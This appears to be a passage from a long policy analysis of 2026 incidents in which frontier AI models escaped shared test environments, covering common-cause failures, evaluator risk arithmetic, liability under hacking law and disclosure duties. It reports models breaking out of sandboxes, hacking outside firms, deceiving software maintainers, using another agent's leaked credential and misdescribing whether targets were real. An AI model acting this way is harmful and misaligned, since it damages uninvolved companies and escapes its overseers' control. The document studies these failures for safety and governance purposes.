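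In a cascade, one failure causes the next. If one generator broke down and another burned out under the extra load, repairing the first in time would have saved the second. Failures can also coincide, as when unrelated faults appear in the same month. To tell these cases apart, one can ask which failures would still have happened without a particular fault.

Sealing Irregular's test environments would almost certainly have prevented the break-ins there by models from all four developers, so those were common-cause failures. Sealing them would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face or Mythos 5 from deceiving software maintainers during UK AISI's test. Martin also treats those two cases as separate. The closest case to a cascade was in the UK AISI test, where GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Without that credential, Sol might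 still have gone out of bounds in some other way.

The disclosures came much closer together than the failures did. After the first two, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. It was right to be cautious, because Anthropic had searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Meta's and Google's cases later established a pattern at Irregular rather than across the industry.

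Even so, the separate cases were partly connected. By 2026, models had become capable and persistent enough to get out of test environments that had been adequate for earlier models. That is a common cause in a loose sense, but no single repair would remove it, and the term is more useful for a specific fault that someone can find and fix.

### A shared test environment

Irregular's open internet connection is the clearest example. On 4 August OpenAI wrote that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment". Since Anthropic's models reached the internet by more than one route, the common cause was probably generally poor control of internet access rather than one bad setting.

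The fault also defeated a second precaution. The developers told their models that there was no internet access, but that statement relied on the same misunderstanding of Irregular's set-up that had left the connection open. Because one misunderstanding could defeat both precautions, together they gave much less than double the protection of one.

A fault in a shared environment exposes every developer that uses it, but not every developer will have an incident. If a model breaks out once in 10,000 runs, a developer that runs 20,000 simulations should expect two incidents, while one that runs 2,000 has only an 18% chance of having any. A developer with no incidents may have run fewer tests, so incident counts are a poor way to compare developers' models or how careful the developers are.

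### Shared tasks and scoring

A scoring mistake can affect more developers than a faulty environment can, because it reaches every developer whose models the evaluator has scored. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026).

The mistake was in how METR fitted its curves. METR looks for the horizon *h* and slope β that best match a model's successes and failures. Its software also applied a penalty that grew with β². This common technique, called regularisation, keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme, but here it made every curve slightly too flat.

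A hypothetical example shows why this affected strong and weak models differently. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and the fitted curve has to pass through that point. With a slope of 1, the curve falls to 50% at nine hours. With a slope of 0.95, it falls to 50% at about 10.1 hours, 12% longer. A weak model that solves 10% of one-hour tasks would have a horizon of 6.7 minutes with a slope of 1 and 5.9 minutes with a slope of 0.95, 11% shorter.

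The mistake therefore distorted comparisons between models. It made the strongest ones look better than they were and exaggerated their lead over the weakest. Since newer models are generally stronger, it probably also made progress look a little faster than it was.

A 20% error is small compared with the other uncertainties in the measurement. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. Leaving out METR's public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR thinks this is more likely because a handful of optimisation tasks happened to suit the model than because the public tasks had leaked into its training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

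The human times are another source of error that all developers share. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. According to its later analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If METR overestimates how long a task takes people, every model that solves it looks more capable. METR could fix the regularisation mistake in software, but correcting the human times would mean paying skilled people to work through very long tasks.

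Epoch AI found much more widespread errors in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

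The corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements. We would expect this if wrong answers in the key had lowered every model's score. The errors had little effect on which developer's model ranked best at mathematics, but they made every developer's model look further from solving research problems than it was. In a test of hacking or biology, the same kind of error could make several dangerous models look safe to release.

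Sharing a test can also make such errors easier to find. If the best models from four developers agree on an answer that differs from the key, the obvious thing to suspect is the key. A developer running the test alone would be more likely to blame its model.

### Shared blind spots

A fault that no one checks for can persist even when everyone involved is careful about other things. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later admitted that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. As a result, models without cyber safeguards ran in an environment that Anthropic hardly monitored, even as it worked to secure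 its own systems.

The other developers' own checks probably had the same gap. If OpenAI, Meta and Google first learned of their models' break-ins from Irregular, those checks had missed the break-ins.

A more serious blind spot would be a method that misses the same dangerous ability in several developers' models. This would be almost impossible to notice until someone tested the same models in another way, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. UK AISI and OpenAI ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders when they tested for out-of-scope attacks, which shows how much one kind of test can miss.

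Switching evaluators does not remove a limitation they all share. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, says evaluations become less accurate as they extend from a model to a whole system and then to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

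Evaluators can also share blind spots through their tools. METR uses language models and keyword searches, in addition to manual checks, to flag possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs. If other evaluators used the same language model to choose which runs to review, they would tend to miss the same cases, and having separate staff would help little with runs that no person read.

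### Shared custody of credentials and unreleased models

An evaluator that tests unreleased models has to hold some of their developers' secrets. METR sorts its data into four levels. The two most sensitive levels include access to unreleased models, to models without their safeguards and to models' hidden reasoning, as well as information about training methods, release dates and internal incidents. Someone who stole data or access from those two levels could harm several developers at once.

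METR (2026) describes two security incidents that year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. A flaw in the researcher's app silently disabled the login. An attacker stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks.

METR was slow to notice because its large evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce odd errors. The developer had also given METR free credits, so spending had no natural limit, and at the time there was no way to set one. A bill would probably have alerted a paying customer.

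The March theft seems to have involved only one developer, which METR alerted. The May incident came closer to a common-cause failure. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. They probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving them access. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of evaluation results. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly included some sensitive model outputs.

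In February, METR had said that its researchers could view transcripts only from models they were authorised to use. That is a good control on an evaluation platform, but it doesn't protect a transcript that someone has copied into the wrong database. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR says that the hackers had probed the same service in passing, but that it found no sign they had discovered the flaw or taken anything that wasn't public.

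METR had taken the service offline soon after the tip, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. It was also lucky that the hackers did not try it again. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems and hired a head of security. It hasn't named the developers whose outputs were in the database, so outsiders can't tell how many a theft would have affected.

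### Shared capacity

In response to the tip, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it assessed the attack. This was sensible, but it delayed work on unreleased models, whether or not a particular developer's data was at risk. An evaluator's security problem can interrupt tests for all its customers even if nothing leaks.

The interruption after July was larger. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and by 31 August it had resumed those run by outside partners. Irregular also paused tests after discovering the fault, and UK AISI did not announce until 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations. For part of August, two of the few established outside testers of hacking ability had therefore stopped some or all of their testing.

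Irregular was working again in time to test GPT-6 Astra for its September release. UK AISI's pause may explain why Astra's system card has no results from the institute on hacking ability. The institute could still test the model's alignment in a full simulation, which didn't require a cyber range.

Outside testing has little spare capacity even when nothing has gone wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one measurement involves about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspected cheating. In May 2026, METR had not yet published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it attributes gaps like these to limited capacity. A fault that forces METR to repeat one developer's test could therefore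 delay the next developer's.

### How sharing changes the odds

Reliability engineers often split the risk to each part of a system into its own share and a share it has in common with the others. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Four developers each have a 5% chance of a serious testing failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four developers have one is

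0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625,

or 1 in 160,000. Now suppose that half of each developer's risk comes from a shared evaluator, and that a fault there affects all four. The chance that all four fail is then about 0.025, or 1 in 40, which is 4,000 times higher.

| Developers with a failure that year | Independent failures | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| One | 17.1% | 9.3% |
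| Two | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Three | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| All four | 0.0006% | 2.5% |
| Average number | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average number of failures is the same, 0.2 a year, because each of the four developers still has a 5% chance of failure. Sharing an evaluator makes the failures cluster, so a year with no failures becomes more likely, and a year in which all four developers fail becomes far more likely.

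Because of this clustering, a clean record is less reassuring than it looks. If the chance of a shared fault is 2.5% each year, the industry has about a 78% chance of going ten years without one. After such a decade, developers could easily conclude that the evaluator was safe to depend on, even though the annual risk had stayed at 2.5%.

Four failures at once do the same total harm as four failures spread over several years if the harm simply adds up. They are worse if outside testing stops for everyone, if no developer has an unaffected result for comparison, or if the same few experts have to investigate every case. But one investigation and one repair may also be enough for all four developers, which would make the failures easier to deal with.

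The illustration assumes that sharing an evaluator leaves each developer's risk unchanged, which may not be true. A specialist that builds test environments all year may make fewer mistakes than four developers working separately. If the shared evaluator's skill reduced the common part of the risk from 2.5% to 1%, the average number of failures would fall from 0.2 to about 0.14. The chance that all four developers fail would also fall, to about 1%, but it would still be 1,600 times the figure for independent failures. A good shared evaluator can therefore lower the average risk and still be the most likely cause of all four developers failing together.

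### Finding a shared fault and telling the others

Several customers also have more chances to notice a fault than one customer does. If each of four developers has an independent 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76.

When one developer finds the fault, the others benefit only if someone tells them. If every developer keeps quiet, each has a 30% chance of knowing about the fault, and on average 1.2 of the four will know. If the first to find it tells the rest, there is a 76% chance that all four will know, and the average rises to about 3.

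The calculation also assumes that the developers search in different ways. If they all used the same monitor to check similar samples of transcripts, they would mostly succeed or fail together, and the combined chance would be closer to 30% than to 76%. The Irregular case fits the lower figure. The earliest known break-in was in January 2026, and as far as is publicly known, none of the four developers noticed the open access until late July.

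Sharing an evaluator helped once Anthropic had found the fault, because Irregular knew which other developers had used its environments and told those affected within days. If four evaluators had separately copied the same faulty software from a public source, the other developers might have learned of the fault only through the press.

If anyone had noticed the January break-in and told Irregular, the firm could have closed the connection before Anthropic's models broke out in April and Google's in May. By late July, alerting the other customers could no longer protect the companies that Gemini had entered.

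Google told the public about the incident only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Irregular's affected customers already knew by then, so the delay did not leave them exposed. But earlier disclosure could have helped other evaluators learn from the case, especially those that also use invented company names.

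Warnings can also travel informally, through employees who talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An evaluator that works with several developers is well placed to recognise the same problem in two of them, but only if people in both companies are willing to describe it.

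### One evaluator or several

The strongest reason to share an evaluator is that it makes scores easier to compare. METR's time horizons, for example, put models from several developers on one scale. If each developer hired a different evaluator, a difference between two scores might come from the models, the tasks, the token budgets or the scoring. Using the same test doesn't guarantee equal conditions, though. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so other developers' models are evaluated on a test that one competitor knows better.

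Sharing also saves money. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced Scale AI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of US CAISI. It promised that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes in other countries, and argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own. Scale AI was advertising its services, but repeated testing is expensive. OpenAI also cut costs by asking outsiders to review its gpt-oss experiments instead of repeating them. Such a review can find flaws in the reasoning, but not errors that would appear only if someone else ran the experiments.

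More evaluators would also need more money and more qualified people, who are already scarce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and asked who would pay them. Dividing the same researchers among more organisations might produce more independent opinions, but each group would be smaller and have fewer people to step in when something went wrong.

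The hardest risk to avoid comes from giving evaluators sensitive access. Suppose every evaluator has a 2% chance per year of leaking whatever it holds. A developer's risk of a leak then depends less on how many evaluators exist than on how many it uses.

| Arrangement for four developers | Chance that a given developer suffers a leak | Average number of developers affected |
|---|---|---|
| All four use the same evaluator | 2% | 0.08 |
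| Each uses a different evaluator | 2% | 0.08 |
| Each uses all four evaluators | 7.8% | 0.31 |

Giving each of the four developers a different evaluator prevents a single leak from affecting them all, without raising the risk to any one of them. But nobody gets a second opinion, and the scores become harder to compare. When every developer uses every evaluator, readers get several opinions on each model, but each developer's risk of a leak is almost four times as high. The calculation assumes that every evaluator protects its data equally well, and a new, inexperienced one could be considerably worse at this.

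The main argument for using several evaluators is that they can disagree. As NPR reports, outsiders bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system, and two groups are more likely than one to think of different ways. A second evaluator can also take over if the first has to stop, provided it can do the same work. SecureBio could not have replaced Irregular in August, and METR would have needed time to build cyber ranges.

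Several evaluators can still share a fault. The UK government uses Irregular's scoring framework, and Anthropic now asks all its outside cyber evaluators to follow the same practices. Common rules are better than each evaluator improvising, but if the rules overlook a danger, every evaluator could miss it, so it would be useful for some evaluators to add their own checks.

These considerations favour a small amount of deliberate duplication over using one evaluator or many. For routine measurements, one evaluator with a good record is probably enough, since comparability matters most and a mistake like METR's can be corrected later. For a question that could decide whether a dangerous model is released, a second evaluator is worth the extra cost and risk. The two could share a few tasks, so that readers could compare their scores, and choose the rest separately. They should use different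 monitors and build their own test environments, because a second evaluator that ran a copy of the first one's simulated company would also copy its faults.

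## Who answers for a failed test

When a test harms people outside it, "responsible" can mean several things. Anyone whose act or omission contributed to the harm is causally responsible. Whoever could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort had control over the risk. Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose. The duty to explain falls on whoever holds the records, because nobody else can tell the victims what happened.

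An organisation can have one of these without the others. PyPI distributed Mythos 5's malicious package, so it helped cause what happened. But it had no part in the test, and its own security systems removed the package.

### Who did which job

Irregular built the environments in which the break-ins happened, and it chose the imaginary company's name. Who did the rest of the work seems to have varied by customer. Anthropic says it regularly runs the tests itself in Irregular's environments before a release. OpenAI writes that Irregular "was running" the tests, and it relies on Irregular's investigation for its account of what the model did.

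A dash marks missing information.

| Job | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the network | Irregular | Irregular |
| Writing the instructions | Anthropic wrote that there was no internet access; Irregular says the instructions also gave the target's name and addresses | The model was told there was no internet access; author – |
| Running the model | Anthropic, apparently with some help from Irregular | Irregular |
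| Removing the safeguards | Anthropic | OpenAI, which assesses testers' requests for weaker safeguards |
| Reading the logs | Both | Irregular; OpenAI's own access – |

This difference probably explains why Anthropic informed Irregular, while Irregular informed OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had its own transcripts, so it could search them and report what it found. Griffin and Metz quote a Meta spokesperson in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

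It also affects who could have noticed the break-ins earlier. Anthropic could have read its transcripts at any time from January. OpenAI may have had less to read, although a developer that runs a model on its own servers would normally have some record of the model's inputs and outputs. If OpenAI kept such a record, it could have noticed too.

### The case against the developer

The developer trains the model and makes the most dangerous decision, to let a model with strong hacking skills run without its usual filters. Mythos 5 kept going despite having good evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic now regrets a training choice that probably contributed to this. Irregular had no control over that training choice or the decision to run the model without filters.

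The developer also gains the most from the test, because it needs the results to release its product. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the costs that OpenAI's own testing imposed on Hugging Face "a classic externality", meaning a cost that falls on people who had no say in the activity. If developers had to pay for the damage, they would have a stronger reason to check an evaluator's network before letting a model into it.

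Anthropic came close to accepting this argument in July, when it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That attitude is useful for an engineering team, because a team that blames its supplier may not correct its own mistakes. But Anthropic was describing its approach to repairs. It wrote in the same passage that many factors had contributed, and it did not admit legal liability or promise the victims compensation.

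Security experts were less forgiving. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, who said that many people in the field would see Anthropic's error as "sloppy". He said an ordinary cybersecurity company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps regulatory action, because such companies routinely test dangerous tools in sandboxes and have to make sure the sandboxes work. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the breaches negligence because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had initially detected its own models' break-ins.

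Ciaran Martin's comparison applies at least as well to Irregular, which is a security firm. If the developer is told it should have controlled everything, it can reasonably reply that it hired an outside specialist partly because the specialist knew more about building these environments.

### The case against the evaluator

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". This fairly describes the immediate cause, and Irregular was selling its skill at this kind of work. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring a model's attacks was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing", and that Irregular should have solved the problem before offering the service.

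Irregular could also have prevented the harm with the least effort. One thorough check of its outgoing connections would have protected all four developers' tests, whereas each developer would have had to discover the fault separately. Only Irregular could have known how many customers were exposed.

Another argument for holding the evaluator responsible is based on its independence. An evaluator is hardly an outside tester if the developer designs the test environment, approves every setting and supervises each run. An evaluator that wants control over its methods should therefore accept responsibility for how they affect other people.

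Meta's statement leaves out Meta's own part. Meta chose Irregular and supplied the model, Muse Spark 1.1, and the statement does not say whether Meta checked the environment. An open connection made the break-in possible, but the model still had to exploit a weakness in someone else's service.

Putting all the liability on evaluators would probably also drive some of them out of the field, because an evaluator as small as Irregular or METR might not be able to get insurance for every loss that a frontier model might cause. Developers would then do more of the testing themselves.

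### Sharing responsibility

Several failures combined to cause the break-ins, and more than one party could have prevented most of them. That is a reason to share responsibility, but sharing it only works if each party knows what it has to do.

A rule of thumb from US negligence law helps to show what each party owed. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose cost is lower than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss, the condition is

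*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100,000 simulations a year, 1 in 10,000 ends in a break-in, and each break-in costs the victim $50,000 (all figures here are invented). The expected loss is 10 × $50,000, or $500,000 a year. A check that costs $20,000 and catches 90% of the faults would prevent $450,000 of that loss, so omitting the check would be negligent.

A second check by the developer, if independent of the first, would catch 90% of what the first missed and prevent another $45,000 in losses. That is more than the $20,000 the check would cost, so the developer should check too, even if it trusts the evaluator. If each check cost $60,000, only one would be worth doing, and the parties would have to agree on who did it. A second check that relied on the evaluator's own description of the network might prevent nothing. Courts do not decide cases by this arithmetic alone, and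 nobody knows the real numbers. But a network test is cheap compared with a lawsuit, and the example shows why "the other party was supposed to check" is often a weak excuse.

It would probably make most sense for victims to claim from the developer first, and for the developer to then recover a share from the evaluator. A company whose database has been stolen cannot know what the developer and evaluator agreed between themselves. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that victims could already sue several defendants over one incident, and that the defendants could then make claims against one another. One expert compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer.

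The contract should assign responsibilities in advance. The evaluator could be responsible for sealing the network, and the developer for testing the seal independently and stating the limits of the task. One named person should be required to watch each run and have the power to stop it. Irregular has said it will work with customers on a clearer process for recording each exercise's set-up and assumptions, which would make this division of responsibilities possible.

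### Intent and permission when a model breaks in

The basic offence under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. According to law firms cited by The Indian Express, no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion.

A court could consider only what the people involved intended. As far as is known, nobody at Irregular or the developers meant to enter a real company's systems, so most criminal cases would then probably fail for lack of intent.

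A court could instead attribute the model's conduct to the company, much as it can attribute an employee's conduct to an employer. It would then have to determine what the model intended, and the models differed. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. When Anthropic questioned the early version of Opus 4.6 about its run, the model answered 79% of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise and 21% of the time that it was real but still part of the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It never said that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated outsider.

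If a court accepted such answers as true, the attack by Opus 4.7 would come closest to intentional unauthorised access. But a defendant would surely cite Anthropic's conclusion that what a model writes is a poor guide to what it believes.

Irregular could authorise attacks on machines it had built, but not on a stranger's website that shared a name with its imaginary company. A model's belief that it has permission does not make an attack authorised, although the belief may be relevant to intent.

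In the closest recent ruling, on 5 August, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim that Perplexity's AI agents had violated the CFAA by covertly accessing customers' private Amazon accounts. The ruling is of limited help here because Perplexity's agents were acting for human users, whereas in Irregular's tests no customer of the victims had asked a model to log in.

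Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) argues that a company could also be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which has a recklessness standard, if it deliberately disabled safety guardrails while keeping an external network connection. This seems to overstate a victim's chances, because the recklessness standard applies only to the damage, and the unauthorised access that causes it must still be intentional. The argument also fits UK AISI's test, where the connection was deliberate, better than Irregular's, where it was not.

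The CFAA also lets victims sue for damage or loss, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a break-in can count towards that sum, so a victim might reach it even if the model took little of value. But the victim has to prove a violation, and the same section excludes claims for negligent software design.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 presents a similar obstacle. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but they too must know they are acting without authority.

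In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim would not have to prove intent, only that a company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Indian Express notes that foreseeability becomes easier to argue as such incidents become more frequent. The developers and Irregular intended the environment to have no internet access, which suggests that they knew why isolation mattered. This weakens a defence a company could raise, that nobody foresaw the break-ins of January to May 2026 because no similar case was publicly known.

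The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle for the victim, because US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial harm without injury or physical damage to property. The theft of a database may count as purely financial harm, and the result could vary by state.

### Claims and official action

The legal action closest to these questions so far concerns OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Irregular. A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein them in. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s AI Goes Rogue and Hacks Another Company* reports that Republican state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve its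 records of the breach.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue. The company had contacted the FBI before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Because OpenAI ran that test itself, the incident is unlikely to settle how a developer and an outside evaluator should divide liability.

Much less is known about official action over Irregular's tests. In August, Alexander Martin of The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victim was considering legal action and whether the police had contacted them. None answered. Google later said it had notified authorities but did not say which ones.

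Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that once a victim files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate and, if an offence is plausible, must indict. Some countries limit prosecutors' discretion in this way, but prosecutors in the US and Britain can decline a case, and the uncertainty about intent gives them a reason to.

Victims may have little evidence of their own. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused the incident held the main record of it and reviewed that record only after an unrelated event. A company can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about, and even if it finds out, it will probably need the developer's or evaluator's transcripts to prove what happened. A duty to preserve those transcripts would therefore help victims almost as much as a clearer rule on liability.

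### Whom an evaluator should tell

An evaluator that finds a fault may have to consider what to tell its other customers, the victims, a regulator and the public. Each would use the information differently, so the same disclosure rule need not apply to all of them.

The victims should be told first, because they may have to change passwords, repair systems or warn their own users. Irregular says it ensured the affected parties were notified. Google's Heather Adkins said the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware", according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Both statements leave out who contacted the victims and what the victims were told.

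Data protection law generally requires the organisation that holds the personal data, here the victim, to report a breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the victim usually has 72 hours to tell the authorities after becoming aware of the breach. A victim that has not noticed the intrusion cannot report it, so if the evaluator stays silent, the victim's users are not told either. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether the company behind the AI must also report the breach.

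Contracts also offer limited protection. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their agreements with AI suppliers require notice of incidents that begin in a supplier's environment. Such a requirement may help a developer or one of its customers, but the company whose name Irregular accidentally used may have had no contract with anyone involved. It would have to rely on a law, or on a promise between the evaluator and developer that was meant to benefit outsiders.

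An evaluator's other customers mainly need to know about the fault. The evaluator could tell them that some of its environments had an open connection between certain dates and that they should all check their runs. It would not need to say whose model had escaped or attach a transcript. The customers might guess that a competitor had had an incident, but they would learn little of commercial value. Contracts should allow such warnings without anyone's consent.

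Transcripts are more sensitive, because they can reveal how an unreleased model reasons and what it can do. Irregular recommends agreeing before an incident on a framework for sharing them. That is sensible, since lawyers for two competitors are unlikely to settle the terms quickly while an intrusion is under investigation.

Confidentiality interferes most with informing the public. Irregular left each affected customer to make its own announcement, and the title of Constantin (2026) describes the result: *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. As long as one customer stayed silent, Irregular could not publish a complete account without exposing that customer.

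Google thought it had no duty to disclose the incident because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. This is a poor standard for deciding what the public should know, because the fault that let Gemini into real systems was in a test environment that Google's competitors also used.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until Reuters made it public. Google, too, had waited for a journalist to report an incident before disclosing it.

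A deadline could protect customers without letting the slowest one decide when to publish. Security researchers often set deadlines for software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. An evaluator's contract could similarly allow it to publish the number of incidents, the cause and the repairs after a fixed period, with customers' names removed. Removing names is less effective when there are only four large customers, but some loss of secrecy about who was affected seems acceptable because the aim is to publish the fault.

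The quality of an explanation matters as well as its timing. Alan Woodward told The Record that nothing in Irregular's account was "falsifiable by an outside reader". UK AISI gave a count, named the models, provided timestamps and promised an independent review. Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that others could check its analysis. Irregular could have done much of this without revealing anything about a customer's model, for instance by saying when the connection opened and how many runs used it.

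### What current rules require

The law puts most formal duties on developers. The table compares the EU and US measures that deal most directly with outside assessment or incident reports. It shows California's SB 813 and AB 1405 as 2025 bills, which legislators may have changed since. A dash marks missing information.

| Measure | Does it require outside assessment? | Qualifications for assessors | Who must report incidents? |
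|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, but can do so themselves | None for evaluators that a developer hires | The developer, without undue delay |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, with exceptions | Expertise, experience of testing models, information security, confidentiality | The developer, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
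| California SB 53 | No. Large developers must describe their use of outside assessors | None | The developer, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No. Large developers must describe their use of outside assessors | None | The developer, within 72 hours |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | No. Private bodies could certify developers that volunteered | The state would approve the certifying bodies | The developer, to the certifying body |
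| California AB 1405 (2025 bill) | No. It would regulate AI audits that took place for other reasons | Auditors would enrol with the state and avoid certain conflicts of interest | No incident duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | – |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Independent evaluation is one of its four measures | None specified | – |

Of these, the EU code of practice has the strictest requirements for outside testing. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must use qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

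The code's qualifications might not have disqualified Irregular. The firm had relevant expertise and experience, and it worked under confidentiality agreements. The security requirement mainly protects the developer's secrets. The code does not specifically require an evaluator to show that it can keep a model from harming outsiders, although a cautious developer could read "information security" broadly enough to cover that.

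Under the code, a developer should also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so if they counted as serious breaches, the deadline was 29 July, a day before the public announcement. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic told the EU's AI Office. Anthropic might also argue that no report was due, because the AI Act excludes testing of models before they reach the market. On that reading, developers would not have to report incidents from the most dangerous tests, which take place before release.

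California's SB 53 was already in force, but the Irregular incidents probably did not trigger its reporting duty. The law focuses on deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Stealing a few hundred rows from a stranger's database falls far below that threshold.

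A small incident can reveal a serious fault. The harm would have been much worse if the same open connection had led a model to a hospital instead of a poorly protected website. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason. A similar rule for AI tests could require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment and acts on an outsider's system, even if no one can show damage.

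None of the measures in the table that have a known reporting duty clearly requires a private evaluator to report a fault in its own test environment to a public authority. This matters most when the evaluator runs the test and holds the logs, as Irregular apparently did for OpenAI, because the developer can't report a fault it hasn't been told about. A direct duty on the evaluator would close that gap, and one report could cover every affected customer. The regulator would then see that four incidents had a common cause, which four separate reports might not reveal.

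The voluntary accord does little to change this. It could encourage developers to use outside evaluators, but victims cannot sue over a broken voluntary commitment as they could over a broken law.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In July Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could run the models involved. The agreement it announced on 9 September also gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The two organisations can agree to extend the initial eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

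If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR's findings do not appear to be public. Its list of updates includes a 5 November review of what Anthropic wrote about automated research, but no report on the break-ins. The list is incomplete, since it also omits METR's November paper on time horizons, so METR may have finished even though no report is listed.

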